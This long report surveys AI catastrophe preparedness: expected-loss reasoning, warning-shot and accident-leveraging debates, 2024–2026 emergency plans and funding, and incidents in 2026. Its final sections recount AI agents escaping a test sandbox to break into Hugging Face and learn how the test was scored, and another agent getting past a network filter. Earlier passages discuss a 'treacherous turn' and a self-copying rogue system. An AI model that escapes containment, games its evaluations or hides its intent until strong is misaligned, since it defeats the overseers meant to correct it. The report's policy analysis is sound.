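Someone who thinks recoverable disasters make up 60 per cent of the expected loss should support a protective plan unless it makes catastrophe at least 43 per cent more likely. A plan for running water pumps by hand seems unlikely to do that. But someone who puts the share at 5 per cent should worry even if the plan raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 10.26 per cent, an increase too small to measure. Even if an experiment found that planning reduced public support for an AI law, no one knows how much that would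 change the chance of a catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence on displacement and still disagree about whether to plan.

If planning weakens only the prevention of unrecoverable catastrophes, the limit becomes rf / (1 − r), which is 75 per cent when r is 0.6 but still about 2.6 per cent when r is 0.05.

A small recoverable share also makes any helpful side effect more important. With r at 5 per cent, protection directly removes 2.5 per cent of the expected loss. If a leaflet alarmed voters into demanding a licensing law that cut the chance of catastrophe by 3 per cent, the leaflet would do more good that way than by teaching people to store water. If planning has no effect on prevention, it is beneficial however small r is, as long as it isn't too expensive.

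### How much of the danger is unrecoverable

The first premise is hard to deny, since it requires only that some AI catastrophe could be permanent. The second is much more doubtful because it depends on a probability that nobody knows.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a recoverable AI disaster that kills a million people, and a 1 per cent chance of one that kills all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is 200,000 from the first and 80 million from the second, so the recoverable disaster accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the total. If the chance of extinction is instead one in a million, its expected deaths fall to 8,000, and the recoverable disaster accounts for 96 per cent. On many moral views, however, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Counting those generations could make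 the recoverable share tiny even when extinction is very unlikely.

Estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity differ enormously. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity could survive. The science might be too difficult, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI systems might have goals that don't require destroying us, or people might detect and disable any system whose goals did. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed.

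An optimist who thinks each of the four ways to survive has a 90 per cent chance of success gets a 0.01 per cent probability of destruction. A pessimist who puts each chance at 10 per cent gets 66 per cent, and someone who puts each at 50 per cent gets about 6 per cent. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that there may be other ways to survive, which would make these figures too high. Replying to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that it overestimates the danger by much. Two people can use the method to find where they disagree, but not to settle who is right.

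Some critics think extinction gets too much attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that their case has appeared mostly in the media and that academics have examined it much less. One example is a November 2026 essay in *Breakthrough Journal*. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising what they see as apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. They believe people could use AI to do terrible damage, and that talk of extinction has distracted from those more plausible dangers.

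The essay criticises a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research organisation, tried to rule out ways that AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although a war might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. It found that AI could plausibly cause extinction by heating the climate, because a system might secretly produce huge quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. The critics ask why a system that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

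This objection doesn't necessarily make extinction less likely. If an AI system could take over that much industry unnoticed, the nuclear scenario would also become more plausible. The objection holds only if neither scenario is credible, which depends on what future systems will be able to do.

The critics also argue that every prominent incident so far has involved systems in training or tests meant to push them to their limits. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, for example, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. This is a fair reason not to read too much into those incidents. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry about much more capable systems, and the behaviour of present systems is weak evidence either way about how those would behave. A reviewer in Lawfare called their book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows whether a hostile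 AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The essay's case against extinction also mostly doesn't address permanent loss of control. It argues more convincingly that a disaster doesn't have to be existential to deserve a plan. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave several billion survivors who needed food. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, likewise centre their proposals on resilience.

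### Whether a response could come in time

Nobody can repair an unrecoverable catastrophe, so the third premise depends on whether people can stop a smaller failure from becoming one.

Suppose a rogue AI system starts with ten copies of itself and the number doubles every day. After five days there are 320 copies, and a team with a list of telephone numbers could probably get data centres to disconnect them. After ten days there are about 10,000, and after twenty days more than ten million. A plan that gets the team to work on the fifth day rather than the twentieth could make the difference between a week of disruption and a permanent loss of control. Real systems would not spread so regularly, but as in an epidemic, the spread would be easier to stop early.

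For disasters that spread in this way, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise organisations to detect the damage early, keep people and plans ready to act quickly, and make sure the disaster can't disable the response. They warn, for instance, against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. For AI, the contact list and the procedure for shutting down a data centre should also be kept on paper, because a system that had broken into the network might read or alter the electronic copy.

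The main objection is that a sufficiently capable system might give no early sign of danger. It could behave well until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", and there would then be no chance to respond early. An early response is therefore most likely to work against clumsy systems, or against many systems that cause trouble without a common plan, and least likely to work against the single, very capable adversary that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

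Cappelen and colleagues also object that people would have to keep succeeding. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that a dangerous system gets past its overseers and destroys humanity. The chance that this happens is about 63 per cent over a thousand years, but only about 2 per cent over twenty. So even if response can't keep people safe for ever, it might keep them safe long enough to agree on better prevention.

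In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative kind, many smaller AI-induced harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions, leaving society less able to absorb shocks, until one shock causes an irreversible collapse. Backup pumps would be useless against a superintelligence, but they might prevent this kind of collapse if they kept a city working through one of the earlier shocks.

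The deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, shows on a much smaller scale how one emergency can disable the defences against another. After a terrorist attack on a different airport, controllers diverted planes to Tenerife, where the parked aircraft blocked the usual taxiing route. Planes had to taxi along the runway instead, and two of them collided. Handling the diverted planes better would have been a form of protection after the attack that also helped prevent the collision.

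The third premise is therefore plausible for a sudden takeover but false for at least some slower disasters. Since nobody knows which is more likely, the premise is a good reason not to rely on response plans, but it does little to justify abandoning them.

### Warning shots

Protection may have a less obvious drawback if survivable disasters persuade people to prevent unrecoverable ones. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that alerts people to a larger danger. Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing warning shots could, in some cases, make extinction more likely.

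They argue that a ban on more powerful AI would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, decide that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with rivals who would profit from carrying on. In a 2024 interview that they quote, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that governments had been able to direct industry in the world wars because everyone could see the emergency. With AI, he said, there was only "a line on a graph". An accident could provide a visible emergency. It could also help countries coordinate by drawing attention to a particular capability they could all agree to ban.

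An imaginary case illustrates the argument that avoiding accidents can be harmful. A safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and companies build a more powerful system, which gets past the safety technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, the survivors might have banned the second.

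Only some accidents would lead to a ban. Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to prompt one. A very large accident might, but it is less likely to happen and could be too large to survive. People would also need to see that an AI system had clearly caused the accident, and that its developers couldn't have avoided it with a minor adjustment. A frightening near miss might be enough.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude from this that AI safety researchers should put more effort into "accident leveraging", or working to turn an accident or near miss into a ban. They add that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to prefer liability, which makes companies pay for damage afterwards, to licensing, which requires permission beforehand, because liability is less likely to prevent the accident. They don't claim that everyone should let accidents happen. Preventing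 a particular accident spares the victims and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues' historical evidence is mixed. They say the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and that nobody has built an American nuclear power plant from scratch since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979, and two new ones started operating in 2023 and 2024 at a Georgia site that already had two. They themselves point out that cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. They also acknowledge that no accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years, which is how long they think an AI ban would have to last.

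The argument also creates a problem for critics of protective planning, because it applies more strongly to preventing accidents than to protecting people from them. Anyone who opposes backup pumps because a city without water would be a stronger warning should also oppose safety tests that stop an attack from happening at all. Protection hides less than prevention does, since everyone knows something went wrong when a city loses its water for two days, while the public has nothing to notice when a safety test succeeds. But a very fast recovery might have a similar effect, as few people outside Braham, Minnesota, will remember a pump that was out of order for 90 minutes.

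### The published answer

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred agree that a long-lasting ban may be necessary but doubt that accidents are the way to get one. First, they question whether it is ethical to make serious accidents more likely in order to win support for a ban that might never come and might not be needed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this objection is important. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people and raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and a ban would reduce the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. Allowing the accident would then save eight million lives on average (0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion). But the 10,000 deaths would be certain, while the one percentage point is a guess, and the accident could easily make a ban less likely. Countries might blame each other for it and build military AI systems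 even faster.

Sterri and Skjelbred also think the strategy is unlikely to work. The companies that profit from AI could describe an accident that killed a few people as a technical fault that they had since fixed. An almost existential accident might come too late to rein in the technology. Worst of all, if dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough to cause a fatal accident, there might be no serious accident before it. In that case nobody would gain anything by leaving people unprotected.

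Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about job losses instead. They argue that if AI quickly put many people out of work, labour movements might force governments to ban further research. They also suggest that safety advocates might even support faster automation for a time and oppose measures that soften its effects, because workers "need to feel the pain". This raises the same problem as before, since unemployment benefits are a kind of protection. They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious and could lead to authoritarian governments or greater international tension, but consider it less objectionable than leaving people exposed to accidents.

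In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that accident leveraging does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They only want people to work hard for a ban once an accident has happened. This position is much more defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their earlier suggestion that advocates might prefer liability to licensing because it prevents fewer accidents. They also doubt that unemployment would work better. They know of no good example of fear for jobs leading to a permanent ban on automation, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI becomes to give up.

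The defensible version of accident leveraging would benefit from protective planning. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would depend on whether an AI system caused the disaster and whether a minor adjustment would have prevented it, and a good plan would include investigators who could establish both. Sterri and Skjelbred add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident would have difficulty using it convincingly, and the same is presumably true of people who opposed the plan to help its victims.

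Supporters of a ban would also need to draft a law before the accident, because public concern can fade as quickly as it did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

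## AI emergency and resilience plans, 2024 to mid-2026

Few people who wrote AI emergency plans between 2024 and mid-2026 hoped for a ban. Many expected dangerous capabilities to spread regardless of what the leading companies did, and wanted the rest of society to be ready. Their plans differ considerably in how they treat prevention, and nobody has yet used one in a catastrophe.

### Adapting to capabilities that spread

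*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) begins with the falling cost of building AI. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. A government can supervise a few large companies, but supervising every small firm, and eventually private citizens, would be impractical and undesirable.

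Safeguards on the models don't solve this. Some developers release models without them, small teams can cheaply remove them from models with public weights, and thieves can steal a model. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. If a model refuses to discuss virology, that may hinder a terrorist, but it will also keep students and vaccine researchers from getting help.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend "adaptation", or reducing the harm from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. They divide the path to harm into five stages, which the table applies to an attack on a water plant.

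| Stage | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that is good at breaking into control systems | Train it to refuse such requests, or don't build it |
| Diffusion | Other people get access to the model | Release it gradually, starting with trusted users |
| Use | A criminal group turns it on a water plant | Avoidance: make prosecution likely, even across borders |
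| Initial harm | The group takes over the pump controls | Defence: share warnings between utilities and repair the software |
| Impact | The town goes without water | Remedy: keep spare equipment, repair plans and a compensation scheme |

Adaptation covers avoidance, defence and remedy, none of which changes the model. It is broader than protection because it includes measures that can prevent a disaster without restricting AI. The threat of prison or a software repair, for example, may stop an attack from succeeding. A government that moves money from testing models to repairing software may be making a mistake, but it is still pursuing prevention, only by a different method.

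Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models. They think work on the most advanced systems has focused too heavily on those controls.

### The case for putting resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) went further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk and opposed policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors.

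Narayanan and Kapoor consider such restrictions brittle. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, so a restriction has to hold almost everywhere, and a single leak can defeat it. A society that had relied on the restriction would then have little practice defending itself. Restrictions also concentrate the market. If thousands of businesses depend on the same two or three models, a flaw in one affects a large part of the economy. They would rather put defences where attacks arrive, such as an email filter that can catch a fraudulent message whichever model generated it.

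The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about technology in general in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers nobody predicted. Anticipation works well when people know what is coming and what to do about it, but otherwise they may spend heavily guarding against the wrong danger. Wildavsky preferred to build up wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which are useful in many kinds of trouble.

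He also objected to rules that allow only what someone has already proved safe, because people often find out what is safe by trying it. His example was jogging, which slightly raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it the rest of the time. A regulator who counted only deaths during runs would ban an activity that saves lives.

Wildavsky's advice works only if people survive their mistakes, a condition Bostrom thought extinction would break. Narayanan and Kapoor can follow Wildavsky's advice because they reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, so their preference for resilience depends partly on a forecast. Someone who expects a sudden takeover could accept everything Wildavsky wrote about ordinary technologies and still want to restrict AI.

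### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Organisations such as hospitals adopt it even more slowly because their mistakes can kill people.

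That survey is now old, and Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year. The more serious objection is that attackers can use AI before others adopt it. A criminal gang can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital may take a year to approve a new security system. Slow adoption by careful organisations could therefore make the danger worse, because they would face new kinds of attack with old defences.

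Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with public weights are three to twelve months behind the best closed models. Defenders therefore have roughly that long between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its free availability, unless someone steals the closed model or tricks it into helping sooner. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls such an interval an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare. A well-run bank may be able to repair its software within twelve months, but some small waterworks may need longer to replace their control systems.

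Speed also affects the balance between attack and defence. According to Bengio and colleagues, new AI capabilities have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. If a software company that can repair twenty flaws a month goes from receiving ten reports a month to 110, its backlog grows by 90 a month unless AI also speeds up repairs. Defenders do have an advantage, because they can search their own software before releasing it, and one repair stops every attacker from using that flaw. However, the systems that run the software, such as those at a water plant, stay vulnerable until someone installs the repair.

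Defence is harder in biology than in most software, because a terrorist could release a pathogen in an afternoon, while a vaccine would take months to develop and distribute. This makes the case for restricting dangerous capabilities stronger in biology, and Narayanan and Kapoor's general preference for resilience less convincing. Bengio and colleagues recommend filtering weapons-related material out of training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

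### What an emergency plan contains

An emergency plan has to specify who notices the problem, who takes charge, whom they tell, what they shut down, and how everyone else manages in the meantime. The main documents of this period cover different parts of these questions.

Detection is a weak point in all of these plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Governments depend on developers to test and monitor their own models, with little independent checking. The report recommends adopting a shared definition of loss of control, improving tests and tracking large computing resources.

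China's National Emergency Response Plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full, requires local governments and ministries to monitor "artificial intelligence safety". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. This is rather weak evidence, since the phrase appears once, in a long list that also includes plant diseases and unusual financial movements. The plan's list of emergency types includes cybersecurity and data security incidents but does not mention AI.

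Somebody must then decide that the problem is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this in AI companies' published safety frameworks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended making the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks. It also proposed a national security working group to coordinate the other agencies.

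The Chinese plan assigns responsibility more clearly. The central cyberspace office coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents, and provincial leaders normally take command in the two most serious grades of emergency. The central government can set up a national command if a province cannot cope. In rare and extreme events, officials are to raise the response level decisively, and whoever starts an emergency response must also end it. An AI-driven attack on a water supply could still cause confusion, because the cyberspace office would handle the attack while other authorities handled the water shortage.

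A Chinese guide for companies that provide generative AI, adopted in September 2025, sorts incidents into four levels of severity based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The newsletter AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2. Neither example involves people losing control of an AI system.

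Gruetzemacher instead classifies incidents by the response they justify. A Class 0 incident justifies local measures, such as isolating a single data centre. A Class 1 incident justifies significant restrictions on networks or computing, and a Class 2 incident justifies a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure. Under his principle, officials should accept the harm of a shutdown only when the incident threatens harm on at least a similar scale.

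Protection can let officials act earlier, on weaker evidence that an alarm is real. Suppose a shutdown would cost $2 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the threat were genuine. Officials should then act if they think the chance of a genuine threat is above 10 per cent. If shops and hospitals had backups that halved the cost of the shutdown, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent. For a Class 2 shutdown, however, Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, which might take longer than the incident allows.

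Notification rules are the most developed part of these arrangements. The table combines deadlines described by Zhang and colleagues with information from Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

| Where | What developers or providers report | Deadline | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Incidents at Levels 1 to 3 | Immediately | Guidance |
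| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Law in force |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Law taking effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary code, one way to comply with the AI Act |
| European Union | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | Same code |

These deadlines are useful for investigating an incident but may be too long for stopping one. If a rogue system were doubling its copies every day, a two-day delay would leave officials facing four times as many. The European code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less inclined to wait for their lawyers before reporting. In China, officials must not delay, falsify or conceal emergency reports, and the authorities should normally hold a first press conference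 within 24 hours.

Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. In mild cases a company can do this alone, as Google did in February 2024 when it suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. For larger incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends separate arrangements for accidents and for AI systems that resist efforts to stop them.

Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the curbs that followed the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of regulators learning from a failure. Automated trading seems to have contributed to that sudden fall in share prices. The response to a hostile system should escalate through increasingly severe steps, each approved by a more senior official and reversed only after investigators confirm that the threat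 is gone. A government could install circuit breakers now without much controversy, but would need new national security powers for the most severe steps.

Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity may be insufficient and that containment needs advances in AI safety research. Their containment recommendations include making models safer in the first place. This gives governments a practical reason not to cut prevention research to fund emergency response, because responders would depend on that research.

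The Chinese plan has the most detail on providing people with water, food, power and information while responders work, mainly because its drafters could draw on experience with floods and earthquakes. Named ministries and companies must provide emergency generators, communications and transport, and local governments must keep supplies and shelters. For remote areas that electronic warnings may not reach, the plan suggests gongs, whistles and knocking on doors. These methods would also work if officials had shut down the internet to contain an AI system.

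Gruetzemacher says no country has acted on existing research into feeding its population after a global catastrophe. CNAS's recommendations on incident response are mostly about coordination, such as joint exercises and updated instructions for cybersecurity agencies. They would help officials know whom to contact, but a town that lost its water supply would also need water delivered.

Recovery would be harder after an AI incident than after most floods, because the shutdown itself might have done much of the damage. Gruetzemacher argues that a good recovery restores services quickly and also preserves accountable government and people's ability to change course later. A country that restored its electricity by giving one company permanent emergency powers would have recovered badly. In China, local governments organise compensation, psychological help and rebuilding, and a province can ask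 the central government for assistance.

CNAS wants a permanent mechanism for investigating emergencies after they happen, and Zhang and colleagues recommend inquiries that blame nobody. The Chinese national plan requires an inquiry into every emergency of the most serious grade, but officials use the findings to decide whom to hold responsible. The risk of blame may deter carelessness, but it may also encourage people to stay silent after an emergency. The plan also makes officials answerable for failing to update their own plans or hold regular exercises.

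The sections of these plans on shutting down a country's computing are the most likely to become what Clarke called fantasy documents, because planners lack the long experience with shutdowns that they have with generators and evacuation.

### Where the plans put prevention

If protective planning displaces prevention, one might expect the plans themselves to neglect it. They treat it in quite different ways.

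| Document | Treatment of prevention |
|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues, 2024 | Separate work on AI models, which adaptation should complement |
| China's national plan, February 2025 | The guiding principle and the first stage |
| RAND report, July 2025 | Included in the recommendations for detection and containment |
| China's generative AI guide, September 2025 | Part of the first phase |
| CNAS, November 2025 | A limited duty, with stronger rules prepared in case they are needed |
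| Gruetzemacher, May 2026 | A separate field, largely outside the framework |

China's official documents give prevention the most prominent place. The national plan begins by putting prevention first and combining it with emergency response. In February 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, discussed AI risks as a matter of public security and called for "preemptive prevention", according to AI Safety in China. The State Council describes its general emergency management goals for 2030 in almost the same words.

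But giving prevention a prominent place in a plan does not guarantee much preventive work. Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing AI measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do less about catastrophic risk. In the generative AI guide, the first phase includes keeping lists of keywords, protecting data and training a response team, none of which would stop a company from building a dangerous system.

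Gruetzemacher's framework deals with what happens after prevention has failed, so it is reasonable for it to leave prevention out. The omission does not show that resilience planning has displaced prevention. His argument that resilience is politically easier than a pause is a better reason to worry about displacement.

The CNAS report comes closest to confirming the critics' suspicion. It recommends good incident response partly to avoid "the kind of panic that could set American AI back years", and cites Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as cautionary examples of what public backlash can do to a technology. Someone who wants an accident to lead to a ban will see this as a plan to keep people from acting on the accident's warning. Protection would then make one kind of prevention, a broad restriction on AI, less likely, and CNAS would regard that as a success.

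CNAS does, however, recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing by developers if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. It also wants officials to prepare policies for various AI risks so that they can act quickly. These preparations could make a general ban less likely and a narrower safety law more likely. Whether this counts as displacement depends on whether the ban or the narrower law would have reduced the danger more.

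Responding to an incident often means imposing restrictions. Early in 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it and be ready to shut it down. The response combined limits on the agent with preparation for its failures.

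A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to China's internet regulator, proposed international emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments and halting the release of models (AI Safety in China summarises it). Such an agreement would respond to a known danger, but it could also prevent a much larger disaster. It would be far harder to negotiate than a shared list of emergency phone numbers, because governments would have to agree beforehand on who could order a halt.

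China seems likely to continue this approach under its 2026–2030 five-year plan. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports a call for managing risks over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The combination is sensible, but it can make it hard to see when emergency planning displaces prevention. A department with a single budget for "AI safety" can move staff from testing models to running emergency exercises without any outsider noticing.

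### What resilience cannot do

The Singapore Consensus added resilience to its research priorities and kept risk assessment, safer development and control. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to make them use those methods. This weakens the argument that resilience is needed because prevention has been tried and has failed, since in many cases developers had not properly tried it.

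Bengio and colleagues still see a role for prevention in models with public weights, where it is hardest. They regard careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Developers have to do this before or during training, so a government that waited until the model had spread would be too late. Bengio and colleagues also want developers to test, before release, how much harm someone could do by retraining the model.

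The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly predicts that safeguards will sometimes fail, and describes stronger infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and better-prepared institutions as ways to absorb the resulting shocks. But it cautions that there is still little evidence about how well many such measures work. No large AI emergency has yet tested most of them.

Neither report presents resilience as a substitute for keeping AI systems under control. In the unrecoverable scenarios, most of the measures in these plans would have to work before control was lost.

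### Who is paying

The largest pledge to AI resilience came from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on AI resilience, which it compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet to protect power grids, hospitals and banks. Even a tenth of that sum would be $2.5 billion for resilience, but the announcement did not specify how much each cause would receive or by when.

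Government programmes have been much smaller. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which included making society more resilient to AI. In July 2025 it and several partners launched a £15 million fund for preventive research into keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. Funding for resilience and prevention therefore grew together, and £8.5 million is too little to explain any serious shortage of money for prevention.

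The clearest case of a developer neglecting prevention is OpenAI's treatment of its team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received the computing power. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The OpenAI Foundation made its resilience pledge more than a year later, so the pledge cannot have diverted money from the team.

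Anthropic gave another reason for weakening its safety policy in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little by stopping alone. The policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks. The change weakened prevention and so made protection more necessary, whereas the displacement claim is that protective planning weakens prevention.

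Protection has also lost resources. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, whose emergency instructions CNAS wants to update for AI, lost about a third of its staff in 2025 during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Those cuts were not made to pay for AI safety testing. Prevention and protection both compete for money with tax cuts, products and everything else that governments and companies would rather fund. The small amount each receives may matter more than whether a few million pounds moves from one to the other.

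None of these figures shows money moving from prevention to protection, but they are poor evidence that it hasn't, because most organisations don't report the two separately. Climate spending is better documented, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI. It would be hard to calculate, because work such as repairing a waterworks' software both prevents attacks and limits their damage. Staff would be easier to count. If government institutes published how many people test models before release and how many prepare for emergencies, researchers could see whether the second group was growing at the expense of the first.

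## AI incidents and public preparedness campaigns, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers, so AI emergencies were no longer hypothetical. Governments and companies responded by increasing both protection and prevention, although by early December Congress had not passed any of the main bills. In the same months, Britain and Ireland urged households to prepare for emergencies in general. Many people bought supplies and some were frightened, but there is little sign that the campaigns made anyone complacent about AI.

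### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a "sandbox", a sealed computing environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. The agents escaped and reached Hugging Face's servers. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, wrote that the model was trying to get the answers to the test. METR's investigators, who reported in August, counted about 700 agents in the attack and thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

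The test looks like a case of risk compensation. OpenAI told its models to attempt advanced hacking with some of the usual safeguards switched off, presumably because it trusted the sandbox. Such tests are also part of prevention, because developers need some way to find dangerous abilities. But if the containment is too weak, a test can cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent.

By 24 August Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI, a research institute that held a discussion of them that day. In a second article, Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, calls the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents "warning shots" and distinguishes their causes. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw, while an outside contractor had mistakenly given Anthropic's models internet access, which they used to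 enter three companies' systems.

None of these break-ins cut off anyone's water or electricity. The alarm they caused led to a bill in Congress within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, but not to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues had expected small accidents to have this limited effect.

### Pauses and plans

The table compares the main measures. The shutdown bill is in the prevention column, though a shutdown would also limit the harm from a system that had already gone wrong.

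| Month | Protection | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| July | Britain updates its risk register and announces a national exercise | Members of Congress introduce a shutdown bill |
| August | Ireland launches its household campaign | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| September | Ireland sends out its booklet | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and OpenAI pauses more of its work |
| October | Axios reports company rehearsals, and Britain announces AI response plans and launches Be Ready | Altman and Musk have by now backed a slowdown, with few details |
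| November | Senators propose more money for cyber defence | Members of Congress introduce a bill for compulsory review before release |

Britain had probably begun work on its July plans before the break-in, since a national risk register takes months to prepare. The new edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure, police communications and national data infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that ministers linked these additions to AI tools becoming more sophisticated and easier to get. The government was also updating its classified emergency plans, known as the War Books, for the first time since 2004.

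In 2027 the British government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW. Ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days responding to simulated cyberattacks and other threats. The exercise should help show whether the plans are what Clarke called fantasy documents, at least for decisions made in Whitehall. It will be a weaker test of whether a waterworks can run its pumps by hand, unless some waterworks take part.

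The companies took the quickest preventive steps. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused the type of training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

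In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, also agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In October, Tom's Hardware wrote that it was unclear what the companies that wanted a slowdown had done to bring one about.

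By then, OpenAI had paused work again after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

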